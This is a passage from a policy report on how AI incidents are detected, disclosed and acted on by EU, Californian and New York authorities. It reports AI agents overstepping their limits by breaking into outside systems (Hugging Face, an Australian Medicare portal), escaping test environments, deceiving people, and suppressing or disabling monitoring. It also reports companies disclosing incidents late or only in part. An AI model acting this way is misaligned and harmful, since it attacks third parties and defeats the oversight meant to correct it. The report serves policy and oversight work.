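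Existing law also deals less well with the attacker's side. HSF Kramer finds it unclear how computer misuse offences apply when an agent breaks in without a human attacker, and who is responsible for what the agent does. Data breach rules are meant to warn people that their information may be at risk. Hugging Face could have given that warning in a notice that did not reveal that a developer had lost control of its agents.

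The argument for leaving the breach to other law is therefore reasonable when applied to the damage, because a state emergency office had little to do for Hugging Face after 13 July. The argument is much less persuasive for the six weeks before the attack, when Hugging Face had nothing to report and only OpenAI could have told officials that its agents were repeatedly getting past their controls.

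## How quickly other AI incidents of 2026 were detected and disclosed

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after connecting its agents to the attack. Most other AI incidents that became public in 2026 took weeks or months to come to light. In the best-documented case, OpenAI knew for about four weeks that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website before telling the government.

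No reporting clock starts until somebody notices the incident, so the table splits each delay at the point of detection.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to disclosure | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to the government and 43 to the public | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: DseWiki, from mid-May | Not established | Weeks, and outsiders published it first | The wiki's moderators, outside researchers and OpenAI |
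| OpenAI: file uploaded to the internet, October 2025 | About 7 months | 114 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: access to an outside chatbot, 20 September | Minutes (alleged) | 5 days at most | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Not established | Not established, but outsiders published it first | Not established |
| Anthropic: three breaches, from April | Not established | Not established; at least 3 months in total for the earliest | Anthropic |
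| Google: several systems, May | Not established | Not established; 3 to 5 months in total | Not established |
| Meta: date not established | Not established | Not established; disclosed in August | Meta |

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered outside systems in May. The model guessed login credentials to get in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late.

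### How OpenAI decided what to disclose

How OpenAI classified an incident seems to have affected how quickly the public heard about it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company put the Hugging Face breach through its normal security process but classified the activity on DseWiki as "misalignment", meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developer intended. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI told reporters the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly. By then, OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

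On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary disclosure policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of earlier incidents. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed timetable. Cases that affect outsiders are treated as complex, with a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The policy therefore sets no fixed deadline for the incidents that matter most to a government.

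One of the six reports concerns a model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 to cite as a source. It appears to be the case about lake sizes that OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The upload did no obvious harm, which may explain the further wait of almost four months before OpenAI disclosed it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it often waited until it had several cases to publish together.

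The incident of 20 September was detected and disclosed much faster. During a training run, an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had published its own account by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India. If the allegation is right, the company missed its own target of pausing suspicious activity within about an hour. Two hours would also be a third of the time available in the water utility example.

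### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the fullest record because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency didn't notice. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia. (The widely quoted figure of 84 days mixes the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email; on one calendar it is 83.)

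The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found the email about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and started checking the flaw on Monday. The agency took the portal offline on Tuesday evening, more than five and a half days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

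Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact, which partly explains the slow escalation. But the agency had incomplete information. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) summarises a later company statement that lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. It also describes activity involving three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies.

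With a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, the report would have come 26 days earlier. The agent had finished long before then, but the flaw it used stayed open until the portal went offline, 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. A late report can still prevent harm if the victim has something left to fix.

However, neither the EU nor the state laws clearly required a report, since nobody was injured and OpenAI never intended to release the model. Reports under those laws also go to public authorities in Europe or the United States, so Services Australia would have depended on an official there to pass on the warning.

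Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches and had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

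### What the known cases leave out

These cases show that an AI company can miss a breach for weeks and then take weeks more to tell the victim. They aren't enough to estimate the typical delay, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered.

Suppose ten agents escape in June, and their developers detect five of the escapes after 10 days and the other five after 300 days. Anyone counting in December would know about only the first five and would put the average delay at 10 days, when the true average is 155. The estimate can also be too high, because a company that stops an escape within minutes, before it does any damage, may never mention it publicly, so the press hears mostly about the slow and embarrassing cases.

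Larger collections of incidents also depend on disclosure. The entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) in the OECD's public incident monitor relies on a news article, so somebody had to disclose the incidents before the monitor could include them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, but it never took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence.

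That last finding offers limited reassurance, because the catalogue would probably miss an incident in which an agent erased the evidence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

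OpenAI's large share of the known cases is weak evidence that its agents are worse than other companies', because a developer that has never looked for incidents will have fewer known ones. OpenAI searched billions of old runs after the Hugging Face breach, and California's investigators have been questioning it since September.

### California's claim of more than 80 incidents

California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about far more incidents than it told the public. According to IBTimes UK, Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint, filed on 16 November, says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested the claim, but if both numbers are right, OpenAI publicly reported at most a third of the incidents.

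OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. The published reply does not address the two figures.

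The severity of the 80 incidents is unclear. Bonta has called them "known incidents" and his office has called them "cyber incidents", but losing control of an agent in a test does not necessarily mean that anyone was attacked. The state may not know much more than the public. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The complaint says the company's answers to subpoenas contained little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

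A gap between 80 and 27 would mean that a company can have dozens of incidents of lost control without any of them appearing in California's reporting system. It would not by itself mean that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because SB 53 requires a report of lost control only if someone dies or is hurt.

The number is also relevant to the concern that wider definitions would overwhelm the authorities with reports. If an official needed two hours for each report, 80 reports would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work. The actual workload would depend on how broadly the law defined loss of control, and OpenAI's count may leave out many trivial cases.

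### Requiring companies to monitor

A duty to monitor agents would shorten the longest delays in the table. Developers might have to keep complete logs, alert staff whenever an agent contacts an outside system without permission, and search old logs when a new kind of failure appears. In August, OpenAI found evidence of the June breach in its own records, so an automatic check might have found the breach the day it happened.

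At present, a company that searches its old records may create reporting duties that it would not have if it didn't search. A monitoring duty would remove some of the advantage of not searching.

But an alert does little good if the agent keeps running. The alleged two-hour delay on 20 September is an argument for making systems pause automatically, although false alarms would then interrupt expensive training runs. Agents that can disable monitors are a harder problem and need monitoring they cannot reach. Potential victims could also help by monitoring their own systems better. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would investigate why its systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

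### Penalties

Fines for failing to report an incident work best when the company already knows about it. If a law had required a report, fines might have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI's email to Australia, but they would have done little about the 54 days before that. They could even discourage a company from looking for incidents.

One remedy would be to count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful developer *would have* discovered the incident. Companies could then no longer gain from not knowing about an incident, but courts would have to decide what counts as careful monitoring when the methods change every few months. They would also be judging in hindsight, which makes almost any missed alert look careless.

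Small fines are another limit. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. In its lawsuit, California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The court might count violations quite differently, and the state also seeks an injunction and OpenAI's profits from the conduct, which could cost the company far more.

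### Whistleblowers

Employees can warn the authorities about an incident their company has found but not disclosed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. Employees who work on the risk of such incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the status of their reports and brief the board every quarter.

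An OpenAI engineer who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach in August would have had uncertain legal protection. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, so the company's silence did not violate it, and the breach of a statistics portal fell far short of a catastrophic risk. The engineer's best argument for protection would have been that the intrusion itself broke a computer-crime law, but it is unclear how those laws apply when an agent breaks in on its own. Going to a newspaper would have been riskier, because California law does not expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

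The law also excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Reports to the attorney general are not guaranteed to stay confidential. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards.

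Legal protection may not be enough if a company's culture discourages employees from using it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI's September framework lets any employee flag an incident, but the company still decides whether to publish it.

### Reports from victims and the public

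The moderators of DseWiki were deleting the agents' pages in June, more than two months before researchers published the story. About half the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Fortune (2026). The moderators' report could have given officials good reason to ask OpenAI about them. The agents' activity later stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests that an early question might have been enough to stop it.

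Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but a volunteer in Germany would have struggled to explain on its form how thousands of strange wiki edits qualified. The form would be more useful to outsiders if they could describe what they had seen and let the office decide whether it legally qualified.

Victims also often can't tell whose agent they are dealing with, as Hugging Face found in July. The account names on DseWiki happened to provide a clue, but not a very reliable one, since anyone can register as "OpenAIResearcher".

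An open channel will also attract mistakes and hoaxes. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said its public inbox was prone to hoaxes. OpenAI's genuine warning sat there for a day and a half. Developers should have a separate, verified line for urgent reports, so their warnings don't wait in a public inbox.

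## What EU authorities can do after a report

EU authorities can take an AI system off the market after a serious incident. Since August 2026, the European Commission can also urgently block a general-purpose model before finishing an investigation. But as far as the public record shows, the Commission has only asked companies questions. Under the AI Act's reporting rules, reports don't go to crisis bodies or cyber-response teams.

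### High-risk systems: a seven-day deadline

After a report about a high-risk system, the national market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. According to Latham & Watkins, these can include a recall, a withdrawal or a ban on supplying the system. A withdrawal stops the system from reaching new customers, while a recall also removes it from existing ones, which for software can mean disabling it remotely. If a system for reading scans misses tumours, only a recall protects patients at the hospitals that already use it.

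The word "appropriate" gives the authority a lot of room. It must respond within seven days, but it doesn't have to ban the system. If the report is incomplete, it might reasonably start by asking for the logs. Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation also normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority restricts its product, so an authority that wants to ban a system within seven days has to rely on the regulation's exception for urgent cases.

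The authority must also tell other public bodies about the incident. Under the copy of Article 73 published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, it must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it has taken no action. If the incident infringes fundamental-rights obligations, the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce them. If a recruitment tool rejects women, for example, it might have to inform an equality body, which may already have complaints about the same tool from people who applied to other employers.

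For the high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, the seven-day limit seems to bind the Office instead, because the Omnibus applies that part of Article 73 to these reports with the necessary changes. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If an American company with a representative in Dublin sells a recruitment system that discriminates against applicants in Lisbon, the Office must inform the Irish authority. These provisions require it to notify the Portuguese authority only before it restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in Portugal.

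A national authority that suspects one of these providers of breaking the Act can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A company's own report therefore gets a much faster response than an authority's suspicion about a company that has not reported.

The Office can also inspect these providers' premises, accept binding commitments from them, and impose fines and periodic penalties on them, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These powers date from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The detailed procedure for using them was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

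### Are the national authorities ready?

It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have an authority that could meet the seven-day deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists delays in setting up these authorities among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that member states are supposed to give the authorities enough resources, but this requirement doesn't guarantee that they will.

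Some authorities have started work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states discussed their experience of market surveillance on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings together their representatives. But even with a full list of appointed authorities, we would know little about how many could handle an emergency, because naming an authority is much easier than hiring people who can read an AI system's logs. Authorities have some time to prepare, since few companies are likely to file reports under Article 73 before December 2027.

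### General-purpose models: from questions to recall

The Commission has no deadline for responding to a report about a general-purpose model, but the AI Act gives it a series of powers, which it exercises mostly through the AI Office.

The Commission usually begins by asking for documents or information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the information required. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission could ask for a very quick answer. But under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, time periods start on the next working day. If the same rule applies to information requests, the deadline in a request sent on Friday evening would start running on Monday.

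If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Act requires the Office to consult the AI Board first. The Board doesn't expect to meet again until early March, so in an emergency the Office would have to consult it between meetings.

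During an evaluation, the Commission can demand the same access that the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the servers that run it. It can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission can appoint outside experts and choose them directly from the Scientific Panel, which should be faster than advertising for them. The Commission's decision must give the company a deadline for providing access, but the evaluation has no time limit.

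The Commission can then request measures from the company. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

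The Commission's listed powers are an awkward fit for incidents. The duty to report incidents is in Article 55, so the Commission can't use its power to request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 to demand a missing report, although it can fine the company for not sending one. It needs an evaluation before it can request steps that reduce a risk, but it doesn't expressly need one to request a model's withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". On that wording, the Commission might be able to have a model withdrawn sooner than it could require better monitoring.

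An agreement with the company may be faster. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the company offers there. Although the Act uses the word "request", a company that ignores one risks a fine.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answering an information request | Set in each request |
| Giving access for an evaluation | Set in each decision |
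| Carrying out the evaluation | No limit |
| Structured dialogue | Optional, no limit |
| Company's comments before a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Normally at least 10 working days, less if urgent |
| Urgent interim measures | No waiting period |
| Company's reply to preliminary findings before a fine | At least 21 days |
| Imposing a fine | Within 5 years of the conduct, or up to 10 if the Commission keeps investigating |

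Suppose the Commission gives a company two weeks to answer its questions and spends one week reading the answers. Arranging access takes another week, testing the model takes three, and hearing the company's comments takes two. If the report concerned an attack lasting six weeks, the attack would have ended at least three weeks before this nine-week process finished.

### Fines

The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

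Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company can reply in up to 50 pages, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the Commission's file. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Each information request or other investigative step restarts the five-year limit for imposing fines. Under the similar draft procedure for AI systems, six kinds of step would restart the period (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These rules are designed for long investigations, and a fine can't stop an attack, but the prospect of one gives a company a strong reason to answer questions quickly.

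### Urgent measures

The closest equivalent in EU law to California's proposed shutdown order is one paragraph of the Commission's procedural regulation. That paragraph lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

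The Commission only needs a *prima facie* finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. The paragraph does not require an evaluation, so the Commission could in principle issue an order within a day of receiving a report.

There must be an apparent breach as well as danger. A company that reports an incident promptly has complied with its reporting duty, so the Commission would have to identify some other failure, such as poor cybersecurity or too little effort to reduce the model's risks. It could probably find one after a serious attack, but would find this harder if the company had taken every sensible precaution and its model was dangerous anyway.

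A company might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, and the first to receive an order may well do so in court. The Commission created this power in an implementing regulation, a type of law that is supposed to fill in the details of an existing act. The two provisions of the AI Act that it cites as its authority concern evaluations and the procedure for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. That argument is reasonable for a market ban but weaker for measures that Article 93 doesn't mention.

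A market ban would also do little about an agent that has already escaped. Suppose an agent running in a Californian data centre is attacking a hospital in Porto. Barring European customers from using the model would not stop the attack. The regulation doesn't limit interim measures to market bans, so the Commission could try ordering the company to disconnect the agent. If the company refused, the Commission could threaten it with fines and the loss of its European business, but could not send anyone to shut down the servers.

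### Models not yet on the EU market

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act offers only limited support for this claim. It applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market.

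Much like the reporting duty, the Commission's powers probably cover a test version of a model already on sale in Europe, but not a research model that a company never intends to release.

The Commission would find it harder to act against a new model that a company is about to launch. It would need an apparent breach of the Act, and most of the company's duties for that model begin only when it goes on the market. So although the Commission has the power to prevent a model "from being made available on the market", it might have to wait for the launch and issue its order the same day.

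The Commission has more influence over companies that already sell other models in Europe. It can question them about their safety practices, and they have reason to cooperate because they want to keep selling there. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said companies always have to report incidents to it, as ECO reports in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This reading stretches the Act's definitions, but no company seems to have contested it publicly.

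The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. One question is whether the evaluators should have access to models a company uses only internally. Such evaluators could spot a dangerous test before anyone filed a report, but the Office is still working out how the arrangement would work.

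### What the Commission has done so far

When OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach in July, the Commission could not yet order the company to do anything, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the breach had been "silence".

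The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler may have seen the requests himself, since his firm represents model providers in the EU. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

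The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little misleading. A company may ignore a simple request when the AI Office is investigating an AI *system*, but the rules for general-purpose *models* make no such exception, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't answer. Mondaq also describes such requests as legally binding.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although its powers may depend on that.

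On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions were sent 106 days after the Commission confirmed OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face. There was no recall, and by early December the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine under its new powers.

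The attack on Hugging Face was over before the Commission heard of it, so the slow pace is not in itself a failure. Virkkunen's explanation for the new questions is more worrying. She said the Commission had received incident reports but still had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission can hardly respond to an emergency that the company hasn't noticed.

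The AI Office has opened other channels, including tools for complaints and whistleblowers and a way for businesses that build on a model to report problems. These may help when a company reports late or not at all, but only if someone notices the danger.

An open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter also objected that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was already facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's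 normal budget procedure.

Politics may also make the Commission cautious. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Virkkunen says the Commission always starts by asking for information and can then investigate. Officials dealing with an attack in progress would have to be willing to skip that first step, though it is sensible when they have months to spare.

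### Crisis bodies and cyber-response teams

The AI Act's incident reporting provisions name only the Commission and its AI Office, national authorities and fundamental-rights bodies as recipients. They contain no express route to the EU's crisis arrangements or to cyber-response teams, which help organisations stop and recover from attacks.

Officials can still pass on a warning informally, and other laws may give them a formal way to do so. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive may also require a hospital under attack to alert a cyber-response team itself. But the hospital can only report what it has noticed, and the AI developer may notice the attack first.

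In the Porto example, suppose the developer discovers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that its agent is inside the hospital's network, and emails the AI Office an hour later. The Act doesn't require anyone at the Office to read the email before Monday, or to forward it to a Portuguese cyber-response team. The Commission's urgent powers wouldn't help much either, because the developer is already trying to stop the agent, and the hospital needs someone to call and tell it which machines to disconnect.

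The EU could fix this without giving anyone new powers over AI companies. It could require the AI Office to staff a line at all hours and to forward any report of a continuing attack within an hour to the affected country's cyber-response team. A mistaken warning might make a hospital's technicians lose a few hours' sleep, but a mistaken recall would do much more harm, so the Office could send a warning on far weaker evidence than a recall would require.

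## What state authorities can do after a report

Neither California's nor New York's reporting law authorizes the office receiving a report to order a company to stop its model. Cal OES can read the report and pass it on, and New York's DFS office can also write rules and charge fees. To force a company to act quickly, a state would have to go to court or declare an emergency, and neither law links its reports to those steps.

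### What happens to a report at Cal OES

Cal OES must review every report from a frontier developer, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review. Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public, so it could lawfully leave a victim's warning unread.

According to Counsel Stack, Cal OES or the attorney general may then send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sending it, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. This requirement is sensible when a report describes an unrepaired weakness, but it also gives cautious officials a reason to delay sending the report.

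Cities, utilities, other states and foreign governments are not on the list. In the water utility example, a local body probably needs the warning most, and SB 53 doesn't forbid Cal OES from phoning it. Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose job under the state's Government Code includes sharing threat information with local agencies and utilities. Sending every report of a continuing attack straight to that centre would make sense, but SB 53 doesn't require it.

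The public can't obtain the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act. This may make companies more candid, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside government to find out whether Cal OES acted on a report.

The annual summary will help only a little. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official list of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The summary must combine incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. There are so few frontier developers, and the definition of an incident is so narrow, that Cal OES may have almost no incidents to combine.

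Cal OES could also stop receiving some reports. SB 53 lets it accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then comply with California law by following the federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require reports to California. New York has a similar rule but requires the developer to send the DFS office a copy of its federal report at the same time. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, noted after New York's law was signed that no suitable federal standard existed. If one appears, California would do well to adopt New York's copy requirement before accepting it.

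### Can Cal OES investigate?

SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no power to demand logs, question engineers, inspect a company or order it to do anything. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the office "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior".

At a minimum, Cal OES can arguably demand information. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments investigate matters within their jurisdiction and issue subpoenas, and it gives the director of Cal OES the powers of a department head. The director could argue that AI incidents are now within the office's jurisdiction. A company could reply that the legislature specified what Cal OES does with these reports and did not include investigation.

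Even if the director is right, a subpoena is of little use in the first hours of an emergency, because a company can take days to answer it and a court has to enforce it if the company refuses. Cal OES would depend on cooperation during those hours. A company that has just reported an emergency will often answer the phone, but it may be much less helpful if it expects a lawsuit.

### What California's attorney general can punish

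Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The penalty applies to not reporting an incident, not publishing or submitting a required document, making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits, and not following the company's own safety framework.

The incident itself is not on that list. A company whose agent injures twenty people has complied with the reporting duty if it reports the incident on time. The Institute for Law & AI therefore finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

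If a company reports on time, the safety framework is probably the most useful of the four grounds. Suppose the company promised in its framework to suspend any test in which an agent reaches the internet, but its report shows that one such test ran for another six hours. The attorney general then has a case that doesn't depend on late reporting. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and a promise as vague as taking "appropriate measures" is hard to enforce.

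### What New York's office can do

New York has named its office within the Department of Financial Services the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT may pass a report to any other governmental entity, which is broader than California's list and would include a city in Ohio or the EU's AI Office. The text published by the New York State Senate directs the office to weigh factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk, and to consider informing the state's attorney general. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would be an unexpected benefit of putting the office inside a financial regulator.

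The RAISE Act requires the office to review developers' reports but doesn't specify what to look for. New York's law on computer attacks against local government is more specific. That law, published by Counsel Stack as *Cybersecurity incident reviews*, requires a state commissioner or the commissioner's staff to assess each incident report for possible effects on the health, safety, welfare or security of the state or its residents. The same requirement in the RAISE Act would oblige the office to judge how dangerous each reported incident is.

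The office could use its rulemaking power to require developers to answer its questions within two hours while an agent is still outside their control. Davis Polk notes that the public must have a chance to comment on proposed rules, so the office would have to adopt this rule well before an incident.

From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it registers by filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. But the Act gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement or to cancel one because a model has become dangerous, so registration is not really a licence. If a company doesn't file, the office can, after notice and a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

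The contact details may be the most useful part of the statement in an emergency. Each company must name a main contact and two substitutes to take questions from the office and other government bodies. The Act doesn't require any of them to be available at all hours, but with three direct numbers, an official can still reach the company more easily than by searching its website.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties cover much the same four failures as California's, which also apply only to large developers. The December 2025 version of the Act set the limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

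| Authority | Information it can demand | Power to stop a model | Financial penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | None under SB 53's reporting section; a general subpoena power is arguable | None under that section | None |
| California's attorney general | Documents and answers, by subpoena | Must ask a court | Up to $1 million per violation |
| DFS office | What the Act and its own rules require | None | $1,000 a day for registration failures, plus unpaid fees |
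| New York's attorney general | Documents and answers, by subpoena | Must ask a court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### How ready New York is

Governor Hochul presented the office on 21 September 2026. Its first employee is Marc Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer at a compliance software company, according to the Ukrainian news report *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* (Finance.ua). The report puts the budget for carrying out the RAISE Act at $10.4 million, to pay for computer systems and staff, and says the state had not announced how many people the office would employ.

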